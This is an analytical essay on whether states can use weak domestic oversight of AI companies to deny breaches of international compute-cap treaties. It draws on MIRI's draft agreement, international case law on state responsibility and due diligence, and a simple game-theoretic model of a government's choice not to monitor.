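# Weak domestic oversight of AI companies as a way for states to deny treaty violations

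## What does it mean for a government not to know what an AI company is training?

Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have proposed international treaties to limit the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the proposals would ban developers from training a model with more than a certain amount of computation, or require them to get permission first. States would sign such a treaty, but companies do most of the training. A state with few inspectors and no reporting rules might therefore be able to say truthfully that it did not know a company on its territory had broken the limit. Domestic oversight consists of the laws, staff, reporting duties and inspections by which a state learns what its companies do with computing power. Weak oversight would give a state deniability, the ability to claim ignorance of a violation without anyone showing that the claim is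 a lie.

### Compute, training runs and caps

Compute is the computing work used to train or run an AI system, though the word can also mean the hardware. A training run produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, until the model does well on its training data. The usual unit for the size of a run is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A compute cap is a treaty limit on how many FLOP one run may use.

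FLOP are a rough proxy for how capable, and therefore how dangerous, a model will be. They are also a practical measure because large amounts of compute require specialised chips that few firms make. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the treaty proposals published since 2023 and found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act already uses the top of that range, classing general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as carrying "systemic risk". This classification places extra duties on developers but does not ban the models.

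Researchers disagree about which compute should count toward a cap. Some would count only pre-training, the first and usually largest phase, while others would add the later phases that refine the model, or even the compute used to run it. A company might truthfully report a pre-training run just under the cap and then pass the cap during months of refinement. An official who had read only the first report would not know that the company had passed it.

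### Why the cap reaches companies only through states

A treaty binds the states that join it. A company is not a party, so it ordinarily has no duty to obey the treaty's cap until a state writes the cap into its own law. The proposals assume these two steps. In Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), for instance, an international agency agrees on limits with the signatories, and those limits then take legal force in each signatory country.

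Information about what a company is training has to pass from the company to its government, and then from the government to the international verifier (the body or states that check compliance from outside). If the government learns little from the company, it has little to pass on. Aguirre's design partly avoids this problem by having the custodians of AI chips report their computation to an international office as well as to the domestic agency.

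Most research on verifying AI treaties has focused on states that cheat deliberately. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that governments will play a major role in big AI projects and that well-resourced states will be the ones trying to evade checks. These assumptions are reasonable for designing inspections, since a method that can catch a capable state should also catch a company, but they don't settle what to conclude about the government when a private company broke the rule.

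### The draft agreement of November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is the fullest treaty text on which to test the question. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation which holds that building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would most likely end in catastrophe with present methods. No government has adopted the draft. Its writers say that the political will does not yet exist, and MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 still presents the text as an example of what states could sign. The deniability problem would arise under any cap that a company could break, whether or not MIRI is right about the danger.

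The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and it bans further training above 10^23 FLOP for models that existed before the agreement. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP requires an advance report with all code and data, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs have no oversight. The United States and China form an Executive Council, which oversees a technical body that receives the reports and coordinates the monitoring.

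Under Article IV, each party promises not to conduct banned training runs and not to permit any entity within its jurisdiction to conduct them. A party that "discovers" a run already under way above the thresholds must report and halt it. Discovery requires knowledge, so a state that discovers nothing has nothing to report under that clause. Whether a state can "permit" a run it has never heard of is at least open to argument.

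Article V is stricter. Each party must ensure that every cluster of chips with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents sits in a declared and monitored facility. (An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip; 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Each party must also hand over a register of these clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. Neither duty refers to what the state knew, so a government that truly did not know about an illegal run would still be in breach over the undeclared chips. Most of the simpler proposals look more like a treaty with a cap but no such duties, which would lack this second safeguard.

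Scher and colleagues acknowledge part of the difficulty in their commentary on Article V. They write that gathering chips into declared sites may not give enough assurance if a country could "purposefully undermine its own domestic centralization efforts", and they point to intelligence gathering and short-notice challenge inspections as the remedy. Those inspections need the consensus of the Executive Council, so at the outset either Washington or Beijing could block one.

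### A worked example: Country A

Suppose that Country A has joined a treaty that caps training runs at 10^25 FLOP, which is looser than MIRI's cap and equal to the EU's threshold. A company there trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the government says it did not notice the run. How large an operation would that be?

An H100 can in theory perform 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOP/s) at the 16-bit precision that the draft agreement uses for counting. Real training never reaches the theoretical figure. With 40% as an assumption, and a run of 100 days:

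- 0.40 × 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second ≈ 3.96 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip
- 100 days is 8.64 million seconds, which gives about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP for each chip
- 4 × 10^25 ÷ 3.4 × 10^21 ≈ 11,700 chips
- at an assumed 1.4 kW per chip, including its share of servers and cooling, about 16 MW

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit precision, at which the chip works faster, and calculate that 16 H100s need 7.3 days for 10^22 FLOP. At that speed, Country A's company would need only about 4,700 chips and 6.5 MW for the same 100 days. Scher and colleagues judge that intelligence services can probably locate data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but that it is unclear whether they could locate one with 1,000. The example is therefore near the limit of what outsiders could find without help from Country A's government,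 which is part of the reason for choosing it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that determining how an owner uses a data centre is much harder than locating it. The company could spend the 100 days using the same 11,700 chips to answer customers' questions, or to train ten smaller models that are all legal. If the illegal run proceeds at a constant speed, it passes the cap only on day 25, so an inspector who visited on day 20 would find nothing unlawful yet. Country A's government might know the data centre's address, owner and electricity bill and still not know whether the company was training a model that would exceed the cap.

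### Four explanations for the same run

Suppose the run is discovered, perhaps through a whistleblower, and Country A's government says it is astonished. At least four different sequences of events could have led to that statement.

The government may have ordered the run, for example through a ministry that signed a contract for the model and arranged the power supply. Or it may have tolerated a run that nobody in government asked for, letting it continue after an official read a report about it in week six. In both cases the state had actual knowledge of the run, and its claim to be surprised is a lie. The lie can leave evidence, such as the contract, the report or an official willing to talk.

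The government may instead have arranged not to know. It expected that some company would eventually exceed the cap, but it passed no law requiring companies to report their training runs, gave its AI office four staff and no right to enter company premises, and turned down an offer of help with inspections. When the company trained its model, nobody was required to tell the ministry, and nobody did. In this case the government's surprise is more or less sincere, at least about this particular run.

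Country A may also have honestly not known, because the company deceived it despite required reports and inspections. For example, the company could have divided the work among three sites of 3,900 chips each and described all three as customer service. This is plausible, since Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training could allow several groups of around 5,000 chips to carry out a large run together.

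Arranged ignorance is hard to identify because it looks like honest ignorance from the outside. In both cases, no document shows that the government knew of the training run, because it did not know. The difference lies in why Country A made certain decisions about laws and budgets years earlier, and each of those decisions has a possible innocent explanation. Oversight costs money and may also drive away business. Heim, Fist and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that states would have strong incentives to misuse any access they gained by overseeing compute providers (the companies that rent out computing power), and that the resulting distrust could make providers in countries with oversight regimes less competitive. A government that left its cloud industry alone for this reason would have as few records as one that wanted to stay ignorant. Mixed motives are probably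 the most common, as when officials who already dislike regulation are also not sorry about what they will fail to learn.

A government can arrange not to know what a company is training only if it suspects that there may be something to find. A government that monitors badly without this suspicion is merely careless or poor. How far a general suspicion counts in law as knowledge of a specific violation depends on the legal tests for state responsibility, some of which are based on what a state should have known.

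Existing proposals for telling guilty governments from innocent ones do not resolve cases where a government has arranged not to know what its companies are training. Baker and colleagues suggest that a host government's failure to report a run could indicate complicity, because it can reasonably be expected to detect violations on its territory sooner than an international verifier would. This works well against a government that tolerated the run, but much less well against one that arranged its own ignorance. Country A can reply that with four staff and no right of entry it could not have noticed anything, though whether that excuse should be accepted is a separate question. Scher and colleagues worry that national authorities may have accidentally overlooked chip clusters or deliberately concealed them, but a government that never looked fits neither description very well.

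### The argument, premise by premise

The reasoning that leads from weak oversight to deniability can be set out as follows.

1. A state bears responsibility, or at least blame, for a company's violation only if it knew of the violation.
2. What a state knows about training on its territory depends on how closely it monitors compute.
3. The state chooses how closely it monitors.
4. The violation can benefit the state.
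5. So some states will choose to monitor little.

The last line is a prediction that does not follow from the others by logic alone. For it to hold, a state would also have to value the benefit more than what it loses by not knowing what the company is training. The other lines can be challenged too, each on different evidence.

The claim that a state can be blamed only for violations it knew about is mostly a legal one, so the evidence to check is in court rulings and codified rules on state responsibility. If the law requires states to make reasonable efforts to prevent harm by others, weak monitoring is itself a fault and gives the state no protection. Outside the courts, governments can impose sanctions based on their own suspicions, though Country A's allies will find it easier to ignore a suspected violation if there is no proof. A treaty could also remove the need to prove knowledge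 by presuming that a state knew about violations it failed to monitor for.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), a proposal addressed to the United States, lists greater government knowledge of AI among the benefits of overseeing compute. This supports the premise that a government with weak oversight knows less about what its companies are training. But governments also learn things without trying, from newspapers, foreign intelligence services and whistleblowers, and a run by a famous company at a very large site would be hard to miss. The premise is strongest for mid-sized runs by obscure firms. Testing it means looking at what existing laws require companies to report and what officials actually receive. A compute registry, an official record of where large stocks of AI chips are and who holds them, would weaken the premise by giving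 officials some of this information whether they wanted it or not.

Rich countries have much more choice than poor ones about whether to know what their AI companies are training. A state that hosts 11,700 advanced chips can presumably afford more than four inspectors, but it may not be able to hire people who can read training logs, and a state that cannot monitor its companies has not chosen to be ignorant. A minimum oversight standard in the treaty would remove part of the choice. The relevant evidence is how such standards have fared in other fields, especially whether states met them in practice or only on paper.

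A government that overlooks illegal training could gain tax revenue, a stronger industry or a model that its own agencies can use. On MIRI's view of superintelligence, this gain would be illusory, because the danger falls on everyone, including that government. Few governments would reason that way about Country A's model. MIRI cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, so most officials would see Country A's model, at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, as an ordinary though illegal commercial product.

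Supporting the prediction that some states will act on all this requires a different kind of evidence: cases in which governments weakened their own monitoring to avoid finding out. Such cases are hard to establish because officials seldom write down that they would prefer not to know, and a shrinking inspection budget could equally be the result of a finance ministry trying to save money.

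## Is a state responsible for a company's violation it says it knew nothing about?

In international law, a state can be responsible for failing to prevent a company's violation, even if it did not know about the violation. This is usually less serious than being responsible for the violation itself. A lawyer assessing Country A would first ask whether the company's training run counts as an act of the state. If it does not, she would ask whether the state broke a duty by failing to stop it.

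### When a company's act counts as the state's own

Most of the vocabulary comes from the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. States never turned the articles into a treaty, but courts and foreign ministries rely on them. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it, meaning that it legally counts as the state's own act, and breaches one of the state's international obligations.

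A private company's conduct is not normally attributed to the state. In its commentary on the articles, the Commission explained that international law could in theory hold a state responsible for everything its citizens and companies do. It does not, in order to limit responsibility to conduct that engages the state as an organisation and to recognise that private people act on their own account. The Commission's example is the Tellini case of 1923, in which the chairman and several members of an international commission marking out the Greek-Albanian border were murdered on Greek territory. Jurists consulted by the League of Nations answered that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to pursue the criminals.

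There are few exceptions. Under the Commission's Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is the state's conduct, so Country A would be directly responsible for a training run by a laboratory inside one of its ministries. Article 5 extends this to bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private firm that runs a prison. Training a model is not an exercise of governmental authority, so Article 5 would rarely apply to an AI company.

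Article 8 matters more for Country A. It covers private people who act on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control. The Commission based its account of control largely on a 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states. The ICJ rejected Nicaragua's argument that the United States was responsible for everything done by the contras, the rebels it supported. The United States heavily subsidized the contras, and they depended on it to a high degree, but the court held that their abuses would count as American acts only with proof that the United States had effective control of the particular operations.

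If a ministry in Country A signed a contract for a model that needed 4 × 10^25 FLOP of training, the training run would very probably count as Country A's own act. The case would be weaker if the ministry ordered a capable model and let the company decide the size of the run, because the state must have directed the specific operation that the breach was part of. Tax relief, cheap electricity and speeches about a national champion would fall well short of that standard.

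Knowledge of the run alone would not make it attributable to Country A under Article 8. An official who reads a report in week six and lets the run continue has not directed it. The run could still become attributable to Country A under Article 11 if the state later adopted it as its own, for example by declaring the model national property and using it in its ministries. Merely leaving the model in the company's hands would probably not be enough.

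According to the International Law Commission, a state also cannot escape responsibility by dividing itself into separate legal bodies, because international law treats all its organs as one state. If Country A's AI office received a report of the run and never told the cabinet, the office's inaction would still be the state's inaction, and the cabinet's ignorance would be a weak defense.

The Commission also explained how a state can be responsible for the effects of private conduct. When private individuals seize an embassy, the host state is not responsible for the seizure itself, but it is responsible if it fails to take all necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it. Most of the argument about deniability concerns this kind of failure.

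### What Albania's coastguards could see

The best-known statement of the duty to prevent comes from the Corfu Channel case, in which the ICJ (1949) held that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate the rights of other states. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and sailors died. Three weeks later, British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines from a newly laid field at the same place. Albania said it had known nothing about the mines.

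Britain suggested that Albania had laid the mines itself, but it offered almost no evidence, and Albania had no navy. Britain also argued that Albania had colluded with Yugoslavia, relying on a witness who said he had seen crews load mines onto two Yugoslav ships a few days before the explosions. The ICJ refused to find collusion because the evidence was not certain enough for so grave a charge. It never established who laid the mines. Britain's remaining argument was that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them.

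Several of the rules that the ICJ applied to this argument would govern Country A. A state's control over its territory does not by itself prove that the state knew, or ought to have known, of an unlawful act there, nor does it shift the burden of proof. But other states may ask it for an explanation, and it cannot simply reply that it did not know. It may have to describe, up to a point, how it used its means of information and inquiry. Because a victim can rarely collect direct proof inside another state's borders, the ICJ also allowed the victim to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided that the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt.

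The circumstantial evidence against Albania was strong because Albania had kept a close watch on the channel. Its coastal guns had fired towards two British cruisers in May 1946, its government insisted that foreign ships ask permission to pass, and a commander had ordered the look-out posts to report every movement. Experts appointed by the ICJ calculated that the minelayers needed between two and two and a half hours, and that they must have passed within about 500 metres of the coast. When the experts ran a test on a moonless night, observers at one of the posts heard a blacked-out motor boat at 1,800 metres and saw it at 570 metres. Albania's later behaviour also counted against it. It protested to the United Nations about the British minesweeping but not about the mines, and it opened no investigation, although Greece immediately appointed a commission of inquiry. The ICJ concluded that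 nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. Albania was responsible because it had failed to warn shipping, particularly in the almost two hours between sighting the British squadron and the first explosion.

However, the experts found only that the coastguards must have noticed the minelayers if they kept a normal look-out. Had Albania stationed nobody on the coast, the same test would have shown only what guards could have seen if there had been any. The judgment is therefore an awkward precedent for holding a state responsible for ignorance it arranged, since the proof of Albania's knowledge depended largely on its vigilance.

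Country A has nothing like Albania's look-out posts. Electricity grid and customs records might prove that officials knew about a 16 MW data centre full of advanced chips, but the company could have used those chips to answer customers' questions. Inferring from the data centre that officials knew about the illegal run would leave plenty of room for reasonable doubt. Country A's conduct after the whistleblower came forward would be better evidence. Opening an investigation and seizing the training logs would suggest that the government was surprised, while attacking the whistleblower and investigating nothing would resemble Albania's conduct in November 1946.

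The duty to explain would also put the weakness of Country A's oversight on record. An honest account of how it could investigate would have to mention the four staff, the lack of any right to enter company premises and the offer of help with inspections that it turned down. These facts would not prove that the government knew of the run, but they would matter if the law also covers what a state should have known.

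### What a state should have known

Constructive knowledge means that the law treats a state as knowing something because it should have known it. The ICJ did not need this idea against Albania, because it found that Albania actually knew, but it used the idea in Bosnia v Serbia (2007), which concerned the massacre at Srebrenica in July 1995. The court held that the massacre was not an act of Serbia, because the Bosnian Serb forces who carried it out were not acting on Serbia's instructions or under its effective control. However, it found that Serbia had breached its separate duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent genocide.

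Buchan (2016) explains in *Cyberspace, Non-State Actors and the Obligation to Prevent Transboundary Harm* that a state's duty to act begins when it learns, or "should normally have learned", of a serious risk that genocide will be committed. How much the state must then do depends partly on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit the crime. Serbia's capacity was considerable because of its political, military and financial ties to the Bosnian Serbs.

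Under this test, the state need only have known, or been in a position to know, of a serious risk, not of the specific act. The ICJ accepted that there was no proof Serbia's leaders knew of the decision to kill the men of Srebrenica when it was made. This partly settles how far a general suspicion counts. If Country A's officials expected that some company would exceed the cap, they were aware of a risk. Whether it was serious would depend on particulars, such as a company with 11,700 chips and a public ambition to build a larger model, or a warning from another government. Country A also has far more influence over a company on its territory than Serbia had over an army in a neighbouring country, since it can revoke the company's licences or cut off its electricity.

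The ICJ said, though, that it was interpreting the Genocide Convention, not setting rules for every treaty with a duty to prevent something. A court might well require a state to do less to prevent an oversized training run than to prevent a genocide.

A state that breaches a duty to prevent also faces milder consequences. As Buchan points out, it is responsible for that failure and not for the act it failed to prevent, which affects both the reparation it owes and the measures that injured states may take in response. Bosnia received no compensation for Serbia's failure, because the evidence did not show that Serbia's intervention would have averted the massacre. The difference could be considerable for Country A. If the state ordered the run, it broke the cap itself. If it arranged not to know, other states could normally establish only that its oversight was negligent, and they might struggle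 to show that better oversight would have caught the run. A government might see this difference as a reason to find out less.

### Does a state have to look?

A state should have known what a diligent state would have learned. Due diligence requires a state to make reasonable efforts to prevent harm by others, but it does not require those efforts to succeed. Several courts have held that, at least in some fields, these efforts include monitoring. Where they do, Country A's ignorance is no defence.

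The oldest authority is the Alabama award of 1872. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the *Alabama* for the Confederacy, and Britain, which was neutral, failed to stop it leaving port. The ship captured or burned dozens of Union merchant ships. A treaty of 1871 required the arbitrators to judge whether Britain had used due diligence. Britain argued, among other things, that its laws had given ministers too little power to act. The arbitrators rejected this argument and ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million in gold.

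Country A's excuse that it had no right to enter company premises is similar to Britain's. The International Law Commission later codified the principle that a state cannot use its internal law to escape international responsibility. However, American diplomats had repeatedly warned Britain about the ship, so Britain mainly lacked the legal power to act on information, whereas Country A lacks the legal power to obtain it. Extending the award to Country A's situation seems reasonable in principle, but the arbitrators did not have to decide that question.

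### Monitoring private operators

In the Pulp Mills case (2010), Argentina complained about a privately owned mill that Uruguay had allowed on the river between them. Buchan cites the judgment for the point that due diligence requires a state to exercise administrative control over public and private operators, for example by monitoring them. Uruguay had monitored the mill, and Argentina failed to prove that Uruguay had breached its duty to prevent pollution. Country A would find that defence harder to make because it had no figures to show.

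A year later, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea considered mineral exploration of the deep seabed, which a company can do only if a state sponsors it. Nauru, a small Pacific state, had asked how far a sponsor would be liable, since it could not afford to pay for a company's mistakes. The Chamber said a sponsor must make its best efforts to secure the company's compliance, including by passing laws and supervising the company. It declined to set a lower general standard for developing countries, because companies from rich countries might then set up in poor ones in the hope of lighter controls, and it warned against the spread of sponsoring states "of convenience". An AI developer can also move to a country with lighter oversight by renting chips there.

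Buchan goes further than these decisions. Drawing on the legal scholar Riccardo Pisillo-Mazzeschi, he divides the duty to prevent harm into two. The first, a duty of result, requires a state to have the laws and institutions needed to prevent and punish the harmful conduct, whether or not it knows of a threat. The second, a duty of conduct, requires the state to use them with reasonable care once it knows, or should know, of a threat. On this view, Country A was in breach before the company switched on any chips, because it had no reporting law and no power to inspect.

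If Buchan is right, a state commits a violation by arranging not to know. But the duty of result may demand little in practice. Buchan accepts that states have wide discretion over which laws and institutions to adopt, and that an obligation to take specific measures will usually need a treaty. Country A could pass a short law, give its four officials a title and claim to have met the duty. However, Hersch Lauterpacht wrote in 1928 that a state would find it difficult to escape liability if its laws were comprehensive in theory but incapable of enforcement. A court would still have to decide how weak oversight must be to breach the duty, with no numerical threshold to apply.

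### The case against a duty to monitor

The strongest resistance comes from the law on cyber operations, which has had to address what states owe each other when private hackers use their networks. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), a study by an international group of legal experts, records their disagreement over whether constructive knowledge, meaning that a state should have known, was enough. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) accepted constructive knowledge but rejected a general duty to monitor networks. In 2021, a United Nations group of governmental experts repeated the norm that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, but added that it did not expect states to monitor all such activity.

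CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a collection of official positions that a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia maintains, shows how far governments differ:

| State | Is constructive knowledge enough? | Must the state monitor? |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand (2020) | No, if a binding duty exists at all | Not all cyber activities |
| Norway (2021) | Yes | Not all cyber activities |
| Ireland (2023) | It can be | Not all activities, but the state must act on an identifiable risk |
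| Austria (2024) | Yes | Not at all times, but the state needs a minimum of infrastructure and capacity |

Ireland's government adds that states lack a shared understanding of when constructive knowledge is enough and what standard should apply. This is a fair description of the law, and Country A's lawyers could use the uncertainty in its defense.

These positions bear less directly on AI training than they might seem. The governments reject a duty to watch *everything* on their networks, which would be expensive and would threaten privacy, whereas a compute cap concerns a small number of large sites. Israel's government denies that due diligence is a binding rule for cyber operations. It says that environmental law usually deals with activities that a state controls or oversees, such as a polluting power plant, while cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. A data centre with 11,700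 chips resembles the power plant in that it stands in one place, draws about 16 MW and probably needed several permits.

The computations inside the site are more like network traffic, because nobody can tell from the road whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. A court that reasoned by analogy might therefore expect Country A to know that the site existed and who ran it, but hesitate to expect it to know about each run. Norway's government similarly says that a state is more likely to be at fault for missing well-known, easily detected malware than for missing a sophisticated new kind. By that reasoning, Country A would more likely be at fault for missing a single undisguised site than for missing three sites of 3,900 chips, all with false customer records.

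### Capacity as an excuse

Due diligence requires more of states that can do more, as the ICJ confirmed in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The court described the standard of diligence as stringent because of the seriousness of the threat, but held that it varies with states' capabilities. It added that a state may commit a wrongful act of its own by failing to regulate private emitters. If a court took the danger from advanced AI as seriously, the stringent standard would hurt Country A, though the allowance for capabilities might help it.

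Allowing for capacity is fair to poor states, but it can reward a state for having little capacity. Canada's position on cyber operations is that a state with limited technical capabilities would probably not have to respond to an activity that it failed to detect. Suppose that a neighbouring state, Country B, employs 40 inspectors with a right of entry, and one of them misreads the logs at a similar data centre. Other states could argue that Country B had the evidence and should have known. Country A, which never sent anyone, could argue that its four officials did all they could. On this reading of the law, Country B has weakened its legal position by investing in oversight.

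One reply is that some authorities set a minimum standard for every state. Buchan quotes the International Law Commission's commentary on preventing harm from hazardous activities, which accepts that rich states must take more care than poor ones. But it expects vigilance and monitoring even from poor states, because it considers these a natural attribute of any government. Austria's minimum capacity works the same way.

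The other reply is that capacity should mean what a state could reasonably have built, not what it had at the time. At the H100 price Scher and colleagues give, the company's 11,700 chips cost about $366 million. An oversight office of 50 people, at an assumed $150,000 each, would cost $7.5 million a year, about 2% of that. The comparison is rough because the chips belong to the company, and a poor state that hosts foreign-owned chips may collect little tax on them. Country A also turned down help with inspections, so it can't easily claim it lacked the means.

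Official statements rarely specify which meaning of capacity they intend. The African Union holds that a state's knowledge depends on the information, technical and institutional capabilities, and financial resources available to it. This wording supports both Country A, which would point to its institutions, and its critics, who would point to its budget.

### "Not permit" and "ensure"

The general duty to prevent harm may not cover the illegal training run. Buchan applies the duty to private acts that would be internationally wrongful if a state had committed them, and a run above a treaty's cap would qualify. But several governments, including the Dutch, Irish and Czech, say the duty applies only if the act also has serious adverse consequences for another state. A model that has just finished training may not have harmed anyone. Much therefore depends on what the treaty itself requires,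 starting with the verbs it uses.

Under Article IV of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a party must not permit any entity in its jurisdiction to conduct a banned run. "Permit" can mean giving permission, knowingly letting something happen, or failing to prevent it. Country A would choose one of the first two meanings, which involve knowledge. Its opponents could answer that the ICJ in the Corfu Channel case spoke of not allowing something "knowingly", a word the draft leaves out. They could add that the same article requires a party to halt a run it "discovers", so the lack of any reference to knowledge in the ban on permitting runs looks deliberate. This answer is good but not conclusive, because in everyday speech "permitting" something usually implies knowing about it.

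Article V requires states to "ensure" that larger chip clusters sit in declared and monitored facilities, which appears to make a state responsible even for violations it knew nothing about. But a tribunal could read this as a duty to make the best possible efforts, as the Seabed Disputes Chamber did with a sponsoring state's responsibility "to ensure" a company's compliance. A practical reason to do so is that sixteen H100s fit in two servers, so if "ensure" were a guarantee, even the most careful government would be in breach whenever somebody hid two servers in a warehouse.

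The softer reading would still not excuse Country A. A site with 11,700 chips has more than 700 times the limit of 16, and a government that required nobody to declare chips did not make its best efforts to get them declared. The duty to hand over a register within 120 days is stricter, because a state either delivers the register or does not. The softer reading would mainly protect a government that the company had deceived.

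| What happened in Country A | Is the run the state's own act? | Did the state "permit" the run? | Did it fail to "ensure" that the chips were declared and monitored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government ordered the run | Yes, if it directed this particular run | Yes | Yes |
| Officials learned of the run and let it continue | No, unless the state later adopts it | Yes, from the day they learned of it | Yes, if the site was undeclared |
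| The government arranged not to know | No | Disputed | Yes, even if the duty is only one of best efforts |
| The company deceived a diligent government | No | Probably not | Only if "ensure" means a guarantee |

Treaty drafters can go further if they do so explicitly. The Commission noted that a state can be responsible for private conduct not otherwise attributable to it if it has given a specific undertaking or guarantee, as states did for private activities in space. A treaty could also change who has to prove what the state knew. Without such a clause, other states would have to prove their case against Country A under the ordinary rules.

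### A duty to regulate AI without a treaty

Some lawyers argue that states must already regulate dangerous AI, whether or not they sign a treaty on it. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, base this duty on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. They argue that this has become a general principle of international law. Combined with the right to life in human rights law, it would oblige states to take regulatory action against the risk that AI causes human extinction. They claim only that experts generally agree this risk is above zero, not that extinction is likely.

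Under this argument, Country A would be in breach for having no rules for AI developers, whatever its government knew about any one company. But the argument rests on contested premises. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact scope of the precautionary principle and that there is no scientific consensus on whether AI threatens humanity's existence. A court would also have to accept that the right to life covers a danger this uncertain, including to people outside the state's territory.

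The precautionary principle also deals with a different kind of ignorance, that of scientists who are unsure how dangerous a technology is. Country A's officials may be sure that large training runs are dangerous without knowing that one is under way. A duty to regulate would help only if it included a duty to find out what companies are doing. Otherwise, a government that wanted to stay uninformed could adopt safety rules for AI developers without employing anyone to check compliance.

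## Why might a government choose not to find out?

Knowing about an illegal training run can leave a government worse off than not knowing. Once Country A's officials know, they must either stop the run and lose whatever the state stood to gain from it, or let it continue and risk heavier blame for a deliberate breach. A government that never looks avoids this choice and saves the cost of inspectors. Whether ignorance is worthwhile depends on the size of the gains, costs and penalties, and a small model makes this easier to see.

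### A model of the choice

In the model, Country A's government first decides whether to monitor its AI companies. If it monitors them, it finds any violation in time to stop it; otherwise, it never finds out. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured them, and only their relative sizes matter.

- A company breaks the compute cap with probability q = 0.3.
- The state gains B = 10 from a violation that nobody interrupts, for example through tax revenue or a stronger industry.
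- Monitoring costs c = 2, whether or not a company breaks the cap.
- Outsiders detect an uninterrupted violation with probability d = 0.4.
- If they detect it, the state suffers a penalty of K = 50 if it knew about the violation and N = 10 if it did not.

The penalties stand for anything the state wants to avoid, such as sanctions, reparations or damaged alliances. N is smaller than K because other states can usually accuse a state that didn't know about a run only of negligence, whereas a state that knowingly permits one breaks an explicit promise.

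| Policy | Calculation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor and stop any violation | −2 | −2 |
| Monitor and allow any violation | −2 + 0.3 × (10 − 0.4 × 50) | −5 |
| Do not monitor | 0.3 × (10 − 0.4 × 10) | +1.8 |

A government that monitors would stop a violation, since allowing it would bring an expected penalty of 20 for a gain of 10. Its expected payoff is therefore −2 if it monitors and +1.8 if it doesn't, a difference of 3.8. Of this, 2 comes from not spending on monitoring and 1.8 from the expected profit from violations.

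Not monitoring becomes the worse choice when q(B − dN) < −c. Dividing by q and rearranging gives:

N > (B + c/q) / d

With these numbers, (10 + 2/0.3) / 0.4 ≈ 41.7, so the penalty for ignorance would have to rise from 10 to about 42, more than 80% of the penalty for knowing.

The penalty for deliberate violations, K, doesn't appear in this condition. K has to exceed B/d, which is 25 here, because otherwise a government that monitors would rather allow violations than stop them. Raising K above that level doesn't affect whether the government monitors. If treaty drafters increased K from 50 to 500, Country A would still get −2 from monitoring and +1.8 from not monitoring.

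The term c/q also matters, because a government that expects few violations gets little for its spending on inspectors. If q were 0.05 instead of 0.3, N would have to exceed 125. In the original example, even a government that gained nothing from violations (B = 0) would not monitor, since monitoring costs 2 and the expected penalty for ignorance is only 0.3 × 0.4 × 10 = 1.2. The model therefore predicts weak oversight from careless governments as well as from those seeking deniability, so weak oversight is poor evidence of a government's motives.

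### What the model leaves out

Real governments sometimes learn of violations by accident. Suppose that Country A does not monitor but has a 50% chance of hearing about a violation anyway, perhaps from a newspaper, and then stops it. The expected result of not monitoring falls from 1.8 to 0.9, which is still better than the −2 from monitoring. Accidental discovery makes not monitoring less attractive, but in this model it can't make monitoring worthwhile.

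The model also assumes that outsiders who detect a violation can always tell whether the government knew. If they could prove that it knew in only 30% of cases, and imposed N in the rest, a government that knew would face an average penalty of 22. Allowing the violation would then be slightly better than stopping it (about −1.6 compared with −2), though still worse than not monitoring. A government therefore has less reason to avoid finding out if it expects to get away with lying.

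Companies probably respond to monitoring too. If violations became more common without inspectors and q rose to 0.5, not monitoring would yield 3 instead of 1.8. But after a second illegal run, other states would probably treat the government's ignorance as a choice and raise N.

Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that a government acts as a single decision-maker. An AI office may want more inspectors while the finance ministry wants to avoid paying their salaries and the economy ministry wants the company to grow. Local officials may shield a prominent employer from a national government that does want to know. These conflicting interests can produce the same result as comparing −2 with 1.8, even if nobody makes that comparison.

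The largest omission is that an illegal model might harm the state that hosts it, which is the basis of the opposing case.

### Companies that avoid investigating themselves

Legal scholars have studied a similar problem inside companies. American law has traditionally made a company liable for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if they disobeyed its instructions. The usual argument for this rule, known as strict vicarious liability, is that companies will try to prevent crimes for which they are liable.

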